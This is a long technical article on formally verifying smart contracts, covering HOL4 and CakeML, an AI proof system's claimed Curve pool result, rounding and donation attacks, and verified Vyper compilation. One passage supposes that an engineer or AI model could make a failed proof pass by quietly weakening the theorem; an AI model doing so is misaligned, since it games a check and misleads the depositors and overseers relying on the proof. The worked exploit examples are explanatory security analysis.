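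Kumar and others later extended the result from the kernel to a complete theorem prover, Candle, a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, they have proved that every theorem Candle exports is valid, and the proof extends to the machine code the computer runs.

But Alan uses HOL4, and neither result is about HOL4's own code. The two systems share a logic, as Pitts confirms in *LOGIC*, part of HOL4's manual. The proofs are therefore good evidence that the rules HOL4 is meant to follow are sound, but weaker evidence that HOL4 follows them without error. Norrish describes HOL4's kernel as a "distorted" version of the ideal, partly for speed and partly because of features it has collected over the years. *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that CakeML's version of ML was not sufficient to run HOL4, which was an obstacle to verifying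 HOL4 in the same way. Using the Candle proof as evidence for HOL4 is also circular, because HOL4 checked that proof.

Proofs about programs often require HOL4 to run a long calculation inside the logic, which is slow if every small step goes through the basic rules. Researchers added a faster calculating function to Candle's kernel and proved it correct. *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (2025) reports that they then copied it into HOL4 with only minor changes and ran part of the CakeML compiler about ten times as fast. Verifereum uses this function to run Vyper's test suite on its model of the language.

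Bugs that let a prover of this kind accept a false theorem seem to be very uncommon. Slides by Myreen (2024) include the opening of a paper on Candle, in which he, Kumar and others call such bugs "very rare". HOL4's developers have had decades of use in which to find them. A checked proof is much more likely to mislead a customer because of an error in the formula or in the model of the program.

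### When no proof turns up

If HOL4 rejects a proof, the rule may still be true, because a rejection means only that the attempt failed. If every attempt fails, the customer has to find out why.

Sometimes the rule is false and the program has a bug. Kumar wrote in 2024 that Verifereum should be able to verify any Ethereum application "or fail by finding bugs". The point where a proof gets stuck can reveal the bug, as it did with Alice's transfer to herself. The best evidence of a bug is a specific series of calls that breaks the rule, because anyone can run it and see the result.

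The rule can also be false when the program is safe. Suppose the withdrawal contract has no lock, and a user with a balance of 10 ether withdraws 4. The user is itself a contract whose code deposits the 4 ether again as soon as it receives them. When the withdrawal ends, the balance is 10, but the rule *b*′ = *b* − *a* requires it to be 6. Nobody has lost any money, because the contract reduced the balance before it paid out. The invariant still holds because the user has deposited 14, withdrawn 4 and has 10 left. The engineer should replace the single-call rule here and leave the code as it is.

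Simple mistakes in the specification have the same effect. *Formal verification of secp256k1 modular scalar multiplication* (remix7531, April 2026) describes verifying part of a cryptographic library used by Bitcoin. One proof failed even though the code was correct, because remix7531 had left "mod 2^256" out of a specification, so the formula didn't allow for numbers wrapping round. Failed proofs are a fairly good way to find errors of this kind, but they don't reveal a wrong specification that the code happens to satisfy.

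Sometimes the rule is true but the search isn't good enough to find a proof. A system that kept trying to prove *W* ≤ *D* and never tried *D* = *W* + *B* would fail however long it ran. Better models will fail less often, but no tool can settle every question about every program, because Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Smart contracts are easier than programs in general because the fee for each step limits how long they can run, so the practical limits are usually time and the quality of the search.

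Alan's failure rate would therefore be useful to its customers. Suppose they submit 100 rules, 90 true and 10 false. If Alan proved 72 of the true ones, 28 rules would be left without a proof, and only 10 of those (36%) would be false. An engineer who investigated them all would spend most of the time on code that was fine. If Alan proved 89 of the true ones, 10 of the 11 remaining rules would be false, so a failed search would be a strong sign that a rule was false.

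## What does the proof for Curve promise depositors?

Sequent has announced one result for a paying customer. According to Dina, Alan has proved that no user can take more than a set amount out of one type of Curve pool at the depositors' expense, "whatever they do and in whatever order."

Neither Sequent nor Curve appears to have published the theorem behind this sentence, and the proof files don't seem to be public either. There also seems to be no public information on which type of pool the theorem covers, how high the limit is or what the proof assumes. Without these details, outsiders can't tell how strong the result is. Dina's sentence would be true if the limit were one cent, which would protect depositors almost completely, but also if it were half the pool, which would hardly protect them at all.

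Blockworks' *Curve Token Transparency Filing* lists three kinds of pool: Stableswap for tokens that should have the same value, Cryptoswap for volatile tokens, and FXSwap for pairs of currencies. The examples here use Stableswap because it has the simplest formula, but Sequent's proof may concern another kind of pool.

### How a Stableswap pool works

A basic Stableswap pool holds between two and eight tokens, according to Curve's *plainpool* documentation. Depositors put tokens in and receive shares, which entitle them to a fraction of whatever the pool holds. Traders pay in one token and take out another, for a small fee. The contract sets the price of each trade with the pool formula, which Curve's *Mathematical Derivations* gives as

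A·n^n·Σx + D = A·D·n^n + D^(n+1) / (n^n·Πx)

where

- *n* is the number of different tokens in the pool;
- *x* is the pool's balance of each token, so Σ*x* is the sum of the balances and Π*x* is their product;
- *D* is the total that the pool would hold if all the balances were equal;
- *A* is a setting, the amplification coefficient, and a higher *A* keeps trades closer to one for one.

Suppose a pool holds 100 of token X and 100 of token Y, and *A* is 100. The balances are equal, so *D* is 200. A trader pays in 10 X. As RareSkills' *get_D() and get_y() in Curve StableSwap* explains, the contract keeps *D* fixed during a swap and calculates the new balance of the other token. Here that balance is 90.005 Y, so the trader receives 9.995 Y before fees. The trader would get only 9.09 Y on an exchange that keeps the product of the two balances constant, as many others do.

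Traders get a worse price as the pool becomes lopsided. After they have paid in 90 X, the pool has 11.74 Y left, and the next 10 X buys only 6.99 Y.

Deposits and withdrawals change *D*, so the contract recalculates it each time. If a deposit raises *D* by a tenth, the contract issues a tenth more shares, ignoring fees. *D* divided by the number of shares is therefore a natural measure of a share's value. If a user found a way to take money from the other depositors, this number would fall.

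### Where rounding comes in

For most pools there is no convenient way to solve the formula for *D* directly, so the contract uses Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step. Curvesim, a program that simulates Curve's pools, uses this step:

new D = (A·n^n·Σx + n·T) / (A·n^n + (n+1)·T/D − 1)

Here *T* is the last term of the pool formula, D^(n+1) / (n^n·Πx), calculated from the old guess. After traders have paid in 100 X, the lopsided pool holds 200 X and about 4.76 Y. A common first guess for D is the sum of the balances, 204.76. One step brings the guess to 200.0084, and a second gives the correct answer, 200, to six decimal places.

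The contract can't store those decimals. It counts tokens in their smallest units, which for most Ethereum tokens are a billionth of a billionth of a token, and every division drops the remainder. The pool code described in Cyfrin Updraft's *code walkthrough get d* also stops approximating after at most 255 steps and returns its latest guess, even if the guesses haven't settled. A proof about the pool has to show that the returned value is close enough for every combination of balances it covers.

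Auditors have often relied on experiments here. Zellic's *Stable pool*, part of a review of an exchange that uses the same formula, reports a test in which the code's version of Newton's method and the textbook version reached the same value. Algebra can show that two versions agree for exact fractions, but that doesn't show how far rounding can push the contract's answer from the true one.

A much simpler pool shows why an error of less than one unit can matter. Suppose it holds 10 units of one token and has issued 3 shares, so each share is worth about 3.33 units. Someone cashes in one share, and the contract has to pay a whole number of units. If it pays 4, the extra 0.67 comes from the other shareholders. A careful programmer therefore rounds in the pool's favour, so that the contract pays 3 and the remaining 0.33 stays in the pool for the other shareholders.

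That direction is harder to identify in a Stableswap pool. The contract calculates *D* before and after a deposit and issues shares according to the difference. The new depositor gets too many shares if the earlier value is slightly too low, and too few if the later value is too low.

### One operation and any number of operations

Small errors can add up. Suppose the simple pool always rounds in the user's favour, both when it issues shares and when it pays out. Other people own the 3 shares. In each round, an attacker pays in the largest whole number of units below the price of one share. Rounding turns this into a whole share, which the attacker immediately cashes in. (Paying in a single unit every time would drain the pool faster, but this version keeps each error small.)

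| Round | Units in the pool before | Attacker pays in | Attacker gets back | Units in the pool after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the first round, 3 units should buy 3 × 3/10 = 0.9 of a share, but the contract issues a whole share. The pool then has 13 units and 4 shares, so each share is worth 3.25 units, but the contract pays 4 for one. No single deposit or withdrawal in the table costs the other shareholders as much as one unit, but after seven rounds they have lost 7 of their 10 units.

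A proof that no operation can take more than one unit would therefore be nearly useless to depositors, because after *k* operations it would guarantee only that the loss is at most *k* units. The result Dina reports is stronger, because "whatever they do and in whatever order" means that one limit applies to the whole sequence of operations, however long it is.

With real tokens, an attacker would find it hard to profit by taking one unit at a time. Taking one dollar in USDC, a dollar token with six decimal places, would require a million rounds, and the attacker would pay transaction fees on each. A dollar token with 18 decimal places would require 10^18 rounds. The danger is in unusual states where an error of one unit is worth much more, such as when a pool has very few shares and each is worth a great deal. Testers can easily miss such states, but a proof over all sequences has to cover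 them.

Bitcoinist's *New XRP Lending Protocol Gets Formal Verification In Push For Safer DeFi* reports the same concern from developers verifying a lending system for another blockchain, the XRP Ledger. They see their main challenge as keeping small rounding errors from compounding over a series of operations. Building a mathematical model of the system has already revealed unusual cases that standard tests missed.

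Proving such a limit by induction over calls requires an invariant that tracks accumulated losses. The simplest invariant would be that the value of a share never falls, which holds if every rounding favours the pool. The limit would then be zero. Sequent's "set limit" may be above zero because the computed *D* can be too high or too low, but this is a guess.

### A published limit and its conditions

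Daejun Park (2026) has published a similar theorem with all its conditions in *When the Proof Refuses, You're Looking at an Attack*. The theorem is about a vault, a contract that takes deposits of one token and issues shares in return. Park had already used Lean to prove that the price of a share never falls unless the vault makes a loss, so nobody can profit by depositing and then withdrawing. The new theorem concerns how much depositors can lose to rounding when they do this.

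Park began with the simple claim that for any deposit *a* and any tolerance ε, such as 0.01%, the loss is less than ε·*a*. An AI model failed to prove this. When Park pressed it for a counterexample, it gave one where the deposit was smaller than the price of a single share.

Attackers can create that situation on purpose, in what is known as a donation attack. Suppose the simple pool again has 10 units and 3 shares, but now rounds in its own favour. An attacker who owns all 3 shares sends the pool another 90 units without asking for new shares. The next person deposits 30 units, which should buy 30 × 3/100 = 0.9 of a share. The contract rounds this down to zero, so the newcomer loses the whole deposit.

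The claim therefore needed conditions. Park told the AI model only that the price shouldn't be too high and the deposit shouldn't be too small. The model proposed exact versions until Lean accepted a proof. In the final theorem, the loss is less than ε·*a* if

- the price of a share is at most some cap *P*, and
- the deposit *a* is at least (*P* + 1)/ε.

The Lean proof takes about 80 lines, but the argument is short. Rounding down the number of shares costs the depositor less than one share, which is worth at most *P*. Rounding down the payout costs less than one unit. The total loss is therefore less than *P* + 1, and the second condition ensures that *P* + 1 is at most ε·*a*.

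Park then considered whether depositors would meet these conditions in practice. With a price cap of 1,000 and a tolerance of one part in a million, the smallest deposit covered is about a billion units. For a token with 18 decimal places, that is a billionth of a token, so the theorem covers practically everyone. For USDC, which has six decimal places, it is about $1,000, so the theorem leaves out many small depositors.

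The price cap is harder to guarantee because a donation can push the price above it. Park points to Morpho Vault V2, which limits how fast the price depositors see can rise. A vault without such a limit can have a valid proof and still expose a new depositor to the attack.

Park's theorem limits what depositors can lose by depositing and then withdrawing, while Sequent's limits what another user can take from them. A donation attack involves both, because the existing shareholders gain what the newcomer loses. Whether Sequent's theorem covers such an attack depends on its conditions and its definition of taking money from depositors.

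### What depositors would need to see

Park's Lean files are public. When StarkWare's *Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool* (2026) announced a proof about a system for private payments, the company also released the complete Lean files so that anyone could run the check. Sequent could do the same with its HOL4 files. Readers could then see whether the proof is valid, but they would still have to judge the theorem itself. The most important points to look for are:

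- The code. A proof for two-token Stableswap pools might not apply to pools with eight tokens, and a proof for one version might not apply to the next. A further issue is whether the theorem concerns the Vyper source or the bytecode that actually runs.
- The limit and its unit. A limit in *D*, in tokens or as a percentage of the pool can mean very different amounts of money.
- The meaning of "user". Anyone can open as many Ethereum accounts as they like. If the limit applied separately to each account, an attacker with 1,000 accounts might take 1,000 times as much. A useful theorem has to limit what all the attacker's accounts can take together.
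- The operations. A proof that covered deposits and withdrawals but left out swaps would miss most of what happens in a pool.
- The assumptions about other contracts. A pool moves tokens by calling the contracts that issue them, and a badly behaved token could report false balances or call the pool back.

The last point may be worth checking. According to its documentation in December 2025, Verifereum's mathematical model of Vyper didn't yet include calls to other contracts or the lock against reentrancy, though Verifereum planned to add both. A proof built on that version would have had to assume that nobody could re-enter the pool the way attackers did in 2023. Sequent may have used a newer model or written its own, and Vyper's documentation now describes proofs about source code as available.

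Proving a limit on every possible strategy is ambitious. *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean* deals with a broader version of the problem, in which attackers profit by choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. The paper calls it notoriously difficult to prove an upper limit on these profits because there are so many possible strategies. If Sequent's theorem covers all sequences of calls by all accounts, with few assumptions, it is an impressive result for such a small company.

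### Losses that the limit doesn't cover

Depositors can lose almost everything without anyone breaking the pool's rules. Suppose X and Y in the Stableswap example are each worth a dollar, and then X becomes worthless. People holding X rush to swap it for Y, and after they have put in 100 X, the pool holds 200 X and 4.76 Y. Every swap followed the pool formula and *D* is still 200, but the depositors' tokens have fallen in value from $200 to $4.76.

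If Sequent's limit counted losses at market prices, these swaps would break any limit below about $95, or 48% of the original pool. The limit presumably uses a quantity that the contract can calculate, such as *D* per share. In that case, the proof doesn't protect depositors against a token that collapses.

Depositors also face risk from Curve's administrators. Blockworks explains that Curve's DAO, a body of token holders who vote on changes, can alter the pools' settings but can't withdraw users' deposits. Someone who gained control of the DAO might still do damage by changing *A*. In the lopsided pool, lowering *A* from 100 to 10 would reduce *D* from 200 to about 174, even if no tokens moved. Zealynx, an audit firm, notes that Curve spreads such changes over several days, which makes sudden manipulation harder, but that an attacker could still time a gradual change to coincide with a fall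 in one token's price.

Even an honest change to a pool's settings can let ordinary users exploit it. ChainSecurity's *Curve fxswap v3*, an audit of another type of Curve pool, found that someone could extract value during the last part of a gradual change in settings, and that such a change could break the pool. The most serious problem was a way to extract donations from the pool. Curve's developers dealt with all of these problems. A proof that assumes the settings never change would not rule out attacks that depend on a change.

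A proof about a pool's code can't prevent losses that happen outside the pool. In May 2025, for example, attackers hijacked Curve's web address. *Proposal to Recompensate Users Affected by Curve.fi DNS Hijack* estimates that about 21 wallets were affected and that 20 or so of the smaller victims lost $300,000 in total.

A user can also accept a bad price by mistake. Curve's documentation warns people to set a minimum amount to receive. Otherwise, a bot that sees a pending trade can trade first to worsen the price, let the victim's trade go through, and then trade back at a profit. Most of the victims are traders, but a depositor who adds or removes tokens without a minimum runs a similar risk, even though the contract's records would be correct throughout.

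### Proving the limit again after a change

Dina quotes a statement from Michael Egorov, Curve's chief executive, who said that whenever the pool's code changes, "we can prove depositors' money stays protected by the same ..."

A proof applies to one exact program, so if a programmer changes a line, the old proof doesn't cover the new code. When specialists spent months on each proof, few companies could afford to start again after every change. With Alan, Curve could keep the statement of the limit and search for a new proof. Curve should also be able to reuse the parts of the old proof that concern unchanged functions. Programmers already use tests this way, running the same set after each change to see whether anything has broken.

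Curve spends enough on security for this to be attractive. Swiss Stake (2026), the company that develops Curve's software, had projected audit costs of 1.4 million Swiss francs for the year and hoped to cut them to between 900,000 and 1 million through better planning. A proof of one limit can replace only part of an auditor's work, and Egorov did not say how long a repeat proof takes or what it costs. New pools will also benefit most because, as Blockworks points out, much of Curve's core code cannot be changed.

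Repeating the proof protects depositors only if the theorem stays the same. If a change breaks the limit, the search for a proof should fail, which is a useful warning. But an engineer or an AI model could then get HOL4 to accept a proof by raising the limit or adding an assumption, because the weaker theorem may well be true. Egorov's "same limit" rules out a higher number, but someone at Curve still has to compare the new proof's assumptions with the old ones.

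Some changes to a contract don't require a new proof of the limit. Curve has also worked with Certora, a security company, and the HEVM analysis tool on methods for proving that the optimised and unoptimised versions of a contract behave identically. If they do, any limit on what users can take from one version also holds for the other. If programmers change the contract's behaviour, for example by adding a new kind of withdrawal, they need to prove the limit again.

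## Does a proof about the source code hold for the code that runs?

A proof about a contract's source code holds for the running contract only if the compiler translated the source correctly. The compiler had mistranslated the source of the Curve pools that attackers drained in 2023. Cooper and Kumar want to rule out such errors by proving the compiler correct. Verifereum has published the two models they need, one of Vyper and one of the EVM, but the proof that connects them is unfinished.

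### The layers between a rule and a running contract

Vyper's documentation divides the path from a safety rule to a running contract into five layers. For a proof about withdrawals, they are:

| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| High-level property | The rule that no user can withdraw more than their balance |
| Source semantics | A definition of what the Vyper code does in every case |
| Compiler correctness | A proof that the bytecode does the same as the Vyper code |
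| EVM semantics | A definition of what each bytecode instruction does |
| Deployed bytecode | The code stored at the contract's address |

In the documentation, the "verification gap" is the difference between what someone has proved and what actually runs. Some gap always remains, so the aim is to make it as small as possible.

A proof's depth is the number of layers it holds for. Its breadth is how much of the contract's behaviour it covers, including which functions, properties and sequences of calls. Suppose a pool has ten functions. A proof about the withdrawal function that reaches the bytecode is deep but narrow, and a bug in the deposit function could still empty the pool. If a proof covers all ten functions but stops at the source code, it is broad but shallow, and a compiler bug could empty the pool. Dina says the Curve proof covers anything users do in any order, which describes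 its breadth. Its depth doesn't appear to be public.

The last layer is usually the easiest to check, because anyone can download a contract's bytecode from the blockchain and compare it with the compiler's output. Proxies make this harder, because they forward calls to a second contract that the proxy's owner can often replace. If the owner switches to new code, a proof about the old code does not cover the new code. Vyper's developers wrote in a 2025 grant report that programmers could now build fully functional proxies in the language.

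### The models of Vyper and the EVM

Verifereum's model of Vyper, Vyper-HOL, is an interpreter that takes a contract and a call and computes the result. It has to define details such as the order in which the parts of an expression are evaluated. Suppose `count` is 0, and the function `bump` sets it to 10 and returns 1. Evaluated from left to right, `self.count + self.bump()` is 0 + 1 = 1. If the function runs first, the sum is 10 + 1 = 11. Vyper is supposed to evaluate from left to right, but its compiler has sometimes done the opposite, and the order is undefined for some built-in functions. A proof based on the left-to-right rule could therefore be valid for the model but wrong about the compiler's bytecode.

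HOL4 normally accepts a definition like this only with a proof that the calculation always finishes. Vyper-HOL has such a proof. Vyper makes this easier by forbidding functions that call themselves and requiring every loop to have an upper limit. CakeML programs can run forever, so CakeML's developers needed a workaround. *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes how they gave the interpreter a clock that counts down and stops the calculation at zero. If a program runs out of time however high the clock starts, the model treats it as running forever.

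A proof that the interpreter always finishes doesn't show that it matches the real Vyper language. To check that, Verifereum runs Vyper's own test suite on the interpreter. This is ordinary testing, which can miss cases. In 2021, the same suite had no test for two functions sharing a lock.

Verifereum's model of the EVM serves the same purpose for bytecode. When Kumar presented a draft of the model in July 2024, it still lacked the EVM's built-in contracts, which handle tasks such as checking signatures. He wanted HOL4 to prove the result of every official test automatically.

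Vyper had a formal definition before Verifereum's. The earlier definition, in the repository *vyper semantics*, is written in K, a framework for defining programming languages, and could also compile Vyper programs to bytecode. Programmers could therefore compile a contract with both it and the standard compiler and compare the results, but this could only reveal differences in the contracts they tried.

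### What a compiler theorem states

A Vyper program stores data in named variables such as `balances`, while its bytecode uses the EVM's numbered slots. A theorem about the compiler therefore needs a relation *R*(*s*, *e*) that defines precisely when an EVM state *e* correctly represents a Vyper state *s*. This relation specifies, among other things, which slot holds each variable and each lock.

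Let *p* be a Vyper program and *c* its bytecode. Someone makes a call *x*. According to the model of Vyper, the call gives the result *r* and leaves the state *s*′. According to the model of the EVM, it gives the result *q* and leaves the state *e*′. In symbols:

vyper(*p*, *s*, *x*) = (*r*, *s*′)

evm(*c*, *e*, *x*) = (*q*, *e*′)

The theorem is then:

If compile(*p*) = *c* and *R*(*s*, *e*), then either *q* = *r* and *R*(*s*′, *e*′), or *q* = "out of gas".

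The bytecode must give the same result as the Vyper program and leave matching data behind, unless it runs out of gas, for every program the compiler accepts, every pair of matching states and every call. Ethereum measures computation in gas, and each call has a limited amount.

Together with a proof about the source, the theorem gives a guarantee about the bytecode. Suppose the source proof shows that a successful withdrawal of *a* from a balance *b* requires *a* ≤ *b* and leaves *b* − *a*. Now someone calls the compiled contract and the withdrawal succeeds:

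1. The call didn't run out of gas, so by the theorem the Vyper program would have succeeded too.
2. By the source proof, *a* ≤ *b* and the new balance is *b* − *a*.
3. By *R*(*s*′, *e*′), the slot for this user's balance now contains *b* − *a*.

The two states match again after the call, so the same argument works for the next call, and by induction for any number of calls. The only extra requirement is that the states match at the start, so the compiler proof also has to cover the code that sets up a new contract.

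The Foundation for Verified Software's home page, *Software that cannot fail*, displays a simpler theorem in which the two results are always equal, with no exception for gas. The formula is an illustration, with dots where the proof would go. It would be false for any useful compiler, because a caller can always supply too little gas for the call to finish. It could be true only if the definition of Vyper included the exact gas cost of the compiled code, and the definition would then change with every improvement to the compiler.

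CakeML's theorem has a similar exception for memory. Tan and colleagues proved that a compiled program either behaves exactly as its source code should, or does so up to some point and then stops with an out-of-memory error. They admit that a useless compiler whose programs all ran out of memory immediately would satisfy this theorem. A few simple experiments are enough to show that CakeML is not such a compiler. A verified Vyper compiler would also need ordinary tests to show that its contracts run at a reasonable cost.

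A CakeML program that runs out of memory might stop after printing half its output, but the EVM undoes every storage change made by a call that runs out of gas, so the states from before the call still match. A few contracts read how much gas they have left, so their results depend on the exact bytecode. The theorem has to exclude these contracts or allow for any amount of gas.

It also has to assume that hashing never puts two users' balances in the same place. The EVM has no tables, so the compiler stores each user's balance in a numbered slot, and it gets the number by hashing, or scrambling, the user's address together with the table's own number. If two users shared a slot, a deposit by one would change the other's balance. Nobody knows how to find two such addresses, but there is no proof that none exist.

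### How researchers did this for CakeML

The best practical evidence for compiler proofs comes from a 2011 experiment that Tan and colleagues cite, in which researchers looked for bugs in C compilers. They found bugs in everything they tested except the verified part of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness.

CakeML is a programming language in the ML family. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, in *CakeML* (2014), proved that its first compiler correctly translates source text into machine code. They wrote the compiler as a function in the logic of HOL4, a proof assistant, and then ran it on its own code inside HOL4. This produced a machine-code version of the compiler covered by the same theorem. Without this step, they would have needed an unverified compiler to translate the verified one, and a bug there could have introduced errors into the compiled version.

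A verified Vyper compiler couldn't compile itself, because Vyper is only for smart contracts. But Kumar could write the compiler in HOL4 and use CakeML to turn it into machine code. According to CakeML's website, researchers have already used the project's tools to build verified compilers for three other languages.

The main technique is to divide the translation into small steps. The 2019 version of the compiler used 12 intermediate languages, each of which removed a high-level feature or introduced a low-level one. Every step has its own theorem, with its own relation between the program's states before and after translation. If each step preserves a program's behaviour, so does the whole sequence, and the developers can join the theorems into one for the whole compiler. When they improve one step, they have to redo only the proofs that depend on it.

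This took years of specialist work. The 2019 paper appeared five years after the first, and CakeML's website lists about 50 contributors besides the main developers. Translating the 2019 compiler into CakeML took a computer about 9 hours, and running it on itself inside HOL4 took another 24 to 30.

The first version of CakeML produced slow code. Programs compiled with OCaml, a mainstream language of the same family, ran 3.6 times as fast as CakeML's on a test that computed Fibonacci numbers and five times as fast on a sorting test. By 2019, CakeML's code was close in speed to that of competing compilers on small programs without arrays or other changeable data, but it was still slower on programs that used them. Speed matters even more on Ethereum, where users pay for every step, and programmers may refuse a safer compiler that makes each transaction more expensive. Kumar hopes a proof will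 instead make transactions cheaper, because it would let a compiler shorten code more aggressively without the risk of breaking it. In Vyper, a change meant to shorten the bytecode started the series of mistakes that led to the 2023 attack.

Even after all this, part of the system remained on trust. Kumar and colleagues listed the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean:

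- The model of the processor has to match real processors, at least for the instructions the compiler uses.
- The definition of CakeML has to match what programmers think the language does, unless they generate their programs from HOL4 with a proof.
- A small amount of code sets up the program and handles its input and output.
- HOL4 itself has to be sound, which depends mainly on a kernel of about 1,000 lines.

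Kanabar (2023) reduced the risk of errors in the processor model by generating a HOL4 model of Armv8 processors from a machine-readable specification instead of writing one by hand. For Vyper, the EVM takes the place of the processor, which is an advantage because the EVM is much simpler than a modern processor and has an official test suite.

### Would these proofs have caught the 2023 bug?

A proof about the source code alone would not have caught the bug. The source code does block deposits during a withdrawal, and someone could have proved that. Such a proof might even have done harm by making depositors more confident in a pool that attackers could empty.

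Proving the compiler correct would have caught the bug, provided that the proof covered locks and calls to other contracts. In the JPEG'd pool, the attacker began a withdrawal and made a deposit before it had finished. The Vyper program has a single lock, which the withdrawal has set, so the deposit should fail. In the bytecode, the withdrawal has set slot 2, but the deposit checks slot 0, which is clear, so the deposit goes ahead. The results differ for a reason unrelated to gas, so the theorem is false for this compiler, and no person or AI model could have proved it.

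Someone trying to prove the theorem would have got stuck on the relation *R*, which has to specify which slot represents the lock. Neither slot 0 nor slot 2 would work, because the source program's lock is set during both withdrawals and deposits, but slot 0 is clear during a withdrawal and slot 2 is clear during a deposit. Trying to repair the proof would have led them directly to the compiler bug.

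A proof can also miss a bug if the models leave out the behavior that triggers it. If they left out calls to other contracts, no function could start while another was running. Each function's lock would always be clear when the function started, whichever slot it used, so the faulty compiler would satisfy the theorem. In December 2025, Vyper-HOL still lacked both calls to other contracts and the lock, so a compiler proof based on that version could have missed the bug that led to Sequent. Vyper's documentation doesn't specify whether the model now includes them.

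The earlier bug in version 0.2.14, where a lock shared a storage slot with Yearn's management fee, would have been easier to catch. The bytecode reads a fee above zero as a lock that is already set, so it rejects a deposit that the Vyper program accepts. The mismatch appears without any call to another contract, and a model would need to include only the lock to reveal it.

Vyper has since made this kind of mistake less likely. The developers' 2025 grant report describes a new option that protects a whole contract with one lock, so the compiler has no keys to match up. This also makes a proof simpler.

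### How far the proof for Vyper has got

The grant report listed a fully verified compiler among its future plans. In June 2026, Vyper's documentation said that proofs about source code were available and that the compiler proof was "in active development". It also said that no widely used smart contract language had a complete chain of proofs from rule to bytecode. There doesn't seem to have been a public announcement since then that the compiler proof is finished.

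Researchers have built a verified compiler to EVM bytecode for a small language designed to be easy to verify. Doing the same for Vyper is harder because it already has users and a compiler. Tan and colleagues warn that verifying a compiler not designed for verification would take a prohibitive amount of work in practice. Auditors had raised similar concerns about Vyper's compiler long before the attack. ConsenSys Diligence's *Vyper Preliminary Security Review* (2019) recommended specifying the language completely, because a compiler is hard to check without knowing what it is supposed to do. It also recommended splitting the compiler into smaller steps, because too much happened at once.

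Vyper-HOL provides much of the specification that the auditors asked for. Cooper and Kumar could write a new compiler designed for proof, which programmers would then have to adopt, or they could restructure the existing one and update the proof as that compiler changes. The second option would mean repeated updates, since the developers released two major versions in 2025 and were still improving how the compiler optimises code. It isn't clear from public documents which option they have chosen.

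AI may make a new compiler easier to build. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes Axon, a compiler for which Claude Code wrote all the code and proofs in Lean. Axon is only a partial guide to Vyper, because its code and proofs were new and it had no existing contracts to support.

### Proving the bytecode directly

A customer who can't wait for a verified compiler can have the bytecode itself verified. The compiler then no longer matters, because the proof is about the code that runs. Verifying the bytecode would also have exposed the 2023 bug, if the rule being checked covered deposits made during a withdrawal.

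Researchers have built several models of the EVM for this purpose. Hildenbrandt, Saxena and colleagues (2018) wrote KEVM in K, and Cassez, Fuller and colleagues (2023) wrote a model in Dafny, a language with built-in support for proofs. Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026) presents a model in Lean that also covers Yul, a language that sits between Solidity and bytecode. Card and Marmsoler's model in Isabelle includes all current instructions. It also includes calls between contracts, which are essential for studying reentrancy.

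Plessberger (2026), in *Semantic Verification of Ethereum Smart Contracts*, used KEVM to check whether certain token contracts had the vulnerabilities reported for them in a public database of security flaws. A proof is needed to show that a contract doesn't have a flaw, because testing can only confirm that a flaw exists.

The difficulty with bytecode is that it lacks almost everything that makes a program readable. In Vyper, one short line subtracts a withdrawal from the user's balance. To do the same job, the bytecode has to:

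1. compare the first four bytes of the call's data with a code for each function, and jump to the instructions for withdrawals;
2. read the amount from the next 32 bytes;
3. combine the user's address with the table's number and hash them to find the right slot;
4. load the balance from that slot and stop if it is too small;
5. subtract the amount and store the result in the same slot.

Each of these takes several instructions, which work on a stack of unnamed numbers. The person or AI model writing the proof has to work out what every number means. Kumar's 2024 plan for Verifereum included a tool that would translate bytecode back into readable logic, so that people could reason about it at a higher level.

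Bytecode proofs also go out of date more quickly. A new version of the compiler can produce different bytecode from the same source, and the old proof wouldn't apply to it. With a verified compiler, the source proof would still hold. Suppose that proving a contract's bytecode takes three weeks longer than proving its source, and that verifying the compiler takes 150 weeks. Verifying the compiler would then save time overall after 50 contracts. Proving the bytecode directly is probably less work for a single customer like Curve, but a verified compiler makes more sense for a language with thousands of contracts. It would benefit everyone who uses Vyper, though, not only Sequent's customers.

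Both approaches need an up-to-date model of the EVM. Nethermind's model describes the EVM as it was after Ethereum's Cancun upgrade of March 2024, and the network had upgraded twice more by the time the company announced the model. Upgrades can add instructions or change what existing ones cost. Because the EVM can change even when a contract's code doesn't, Kumar planned to keep Verifereum's model in line with the live version.

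### Checking one compilation at a time

Another method, called translation validation, checks the compiler's work without verifying the compiler itself. Each time the compiler translates a program, a separate tool tries to prove that the output matches the source. *A Layered Certifying Compiler Architecture* recommends this for open-source compilers that change constantly, because developers can build the checking tool largely independently of the compiler. If the compiler has a bug that doesn't affect a given contract, the contract still passes.

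*A Proof-Producing Compiler for Blockchain Applications* (2025) reports a related method for Cairo, a language for another blockchain system. Along with machine code, the compiler produces material for proving in a proof assistant that the machine code meets a high-level specification. The researchers used it on code for checking digital signatures, among other things, and found that they could verify code in real use without delaying work on the compiler.

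This approach would suit Vyper while the compiler proof is unfinished, since the models of both languages already exist. Unlike a verified compiler, it would also help with old contracts. Curve's pools from 2021 will always contain the bytecode the compiler produced that year, but anyone with the source and the right version of the models could still check whether the bytecode matches the source. If Vyper's developers had run this check on the contracts already in use when they fixed the lock in late 2021, they would have learned which pools were in danger, 20 months before the attack.

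## How can proved software still fail?

People can lose money even when a proof covers the bytecode. The engineers may have proved the wrong rule, or the loss may come from something outside their model, such as a stolen key. There may also be a fault in the trusted base, which includes the proof checker, the model and any tool that translates code for the proof.

### Rules that miss the point

Suppose a contract accepts deposits and rejects every withdrawal. It satisfies Dina's example rule, that a withdrawal of *a* from a balance *b* succeeds only if *a* ≤ *b*, because no withdrawal ever succeeds. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true, and HOL4 would accept a very short proof of it.

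A contract in which every withdrawal fails also satisfies the stronger versions of the rule. The requirement that the new balance equal *b* − *a* applies only to successful withdrawals. The invariant *D* = *W* + *B* holds because total withdrawals stay at zero and each balance equals everything its owner has deposited. The Parity Wallet bug caused a loss of this general kind, in which people can't get their money out, and a proof that nobody could withdraw too much would not have prevented it.

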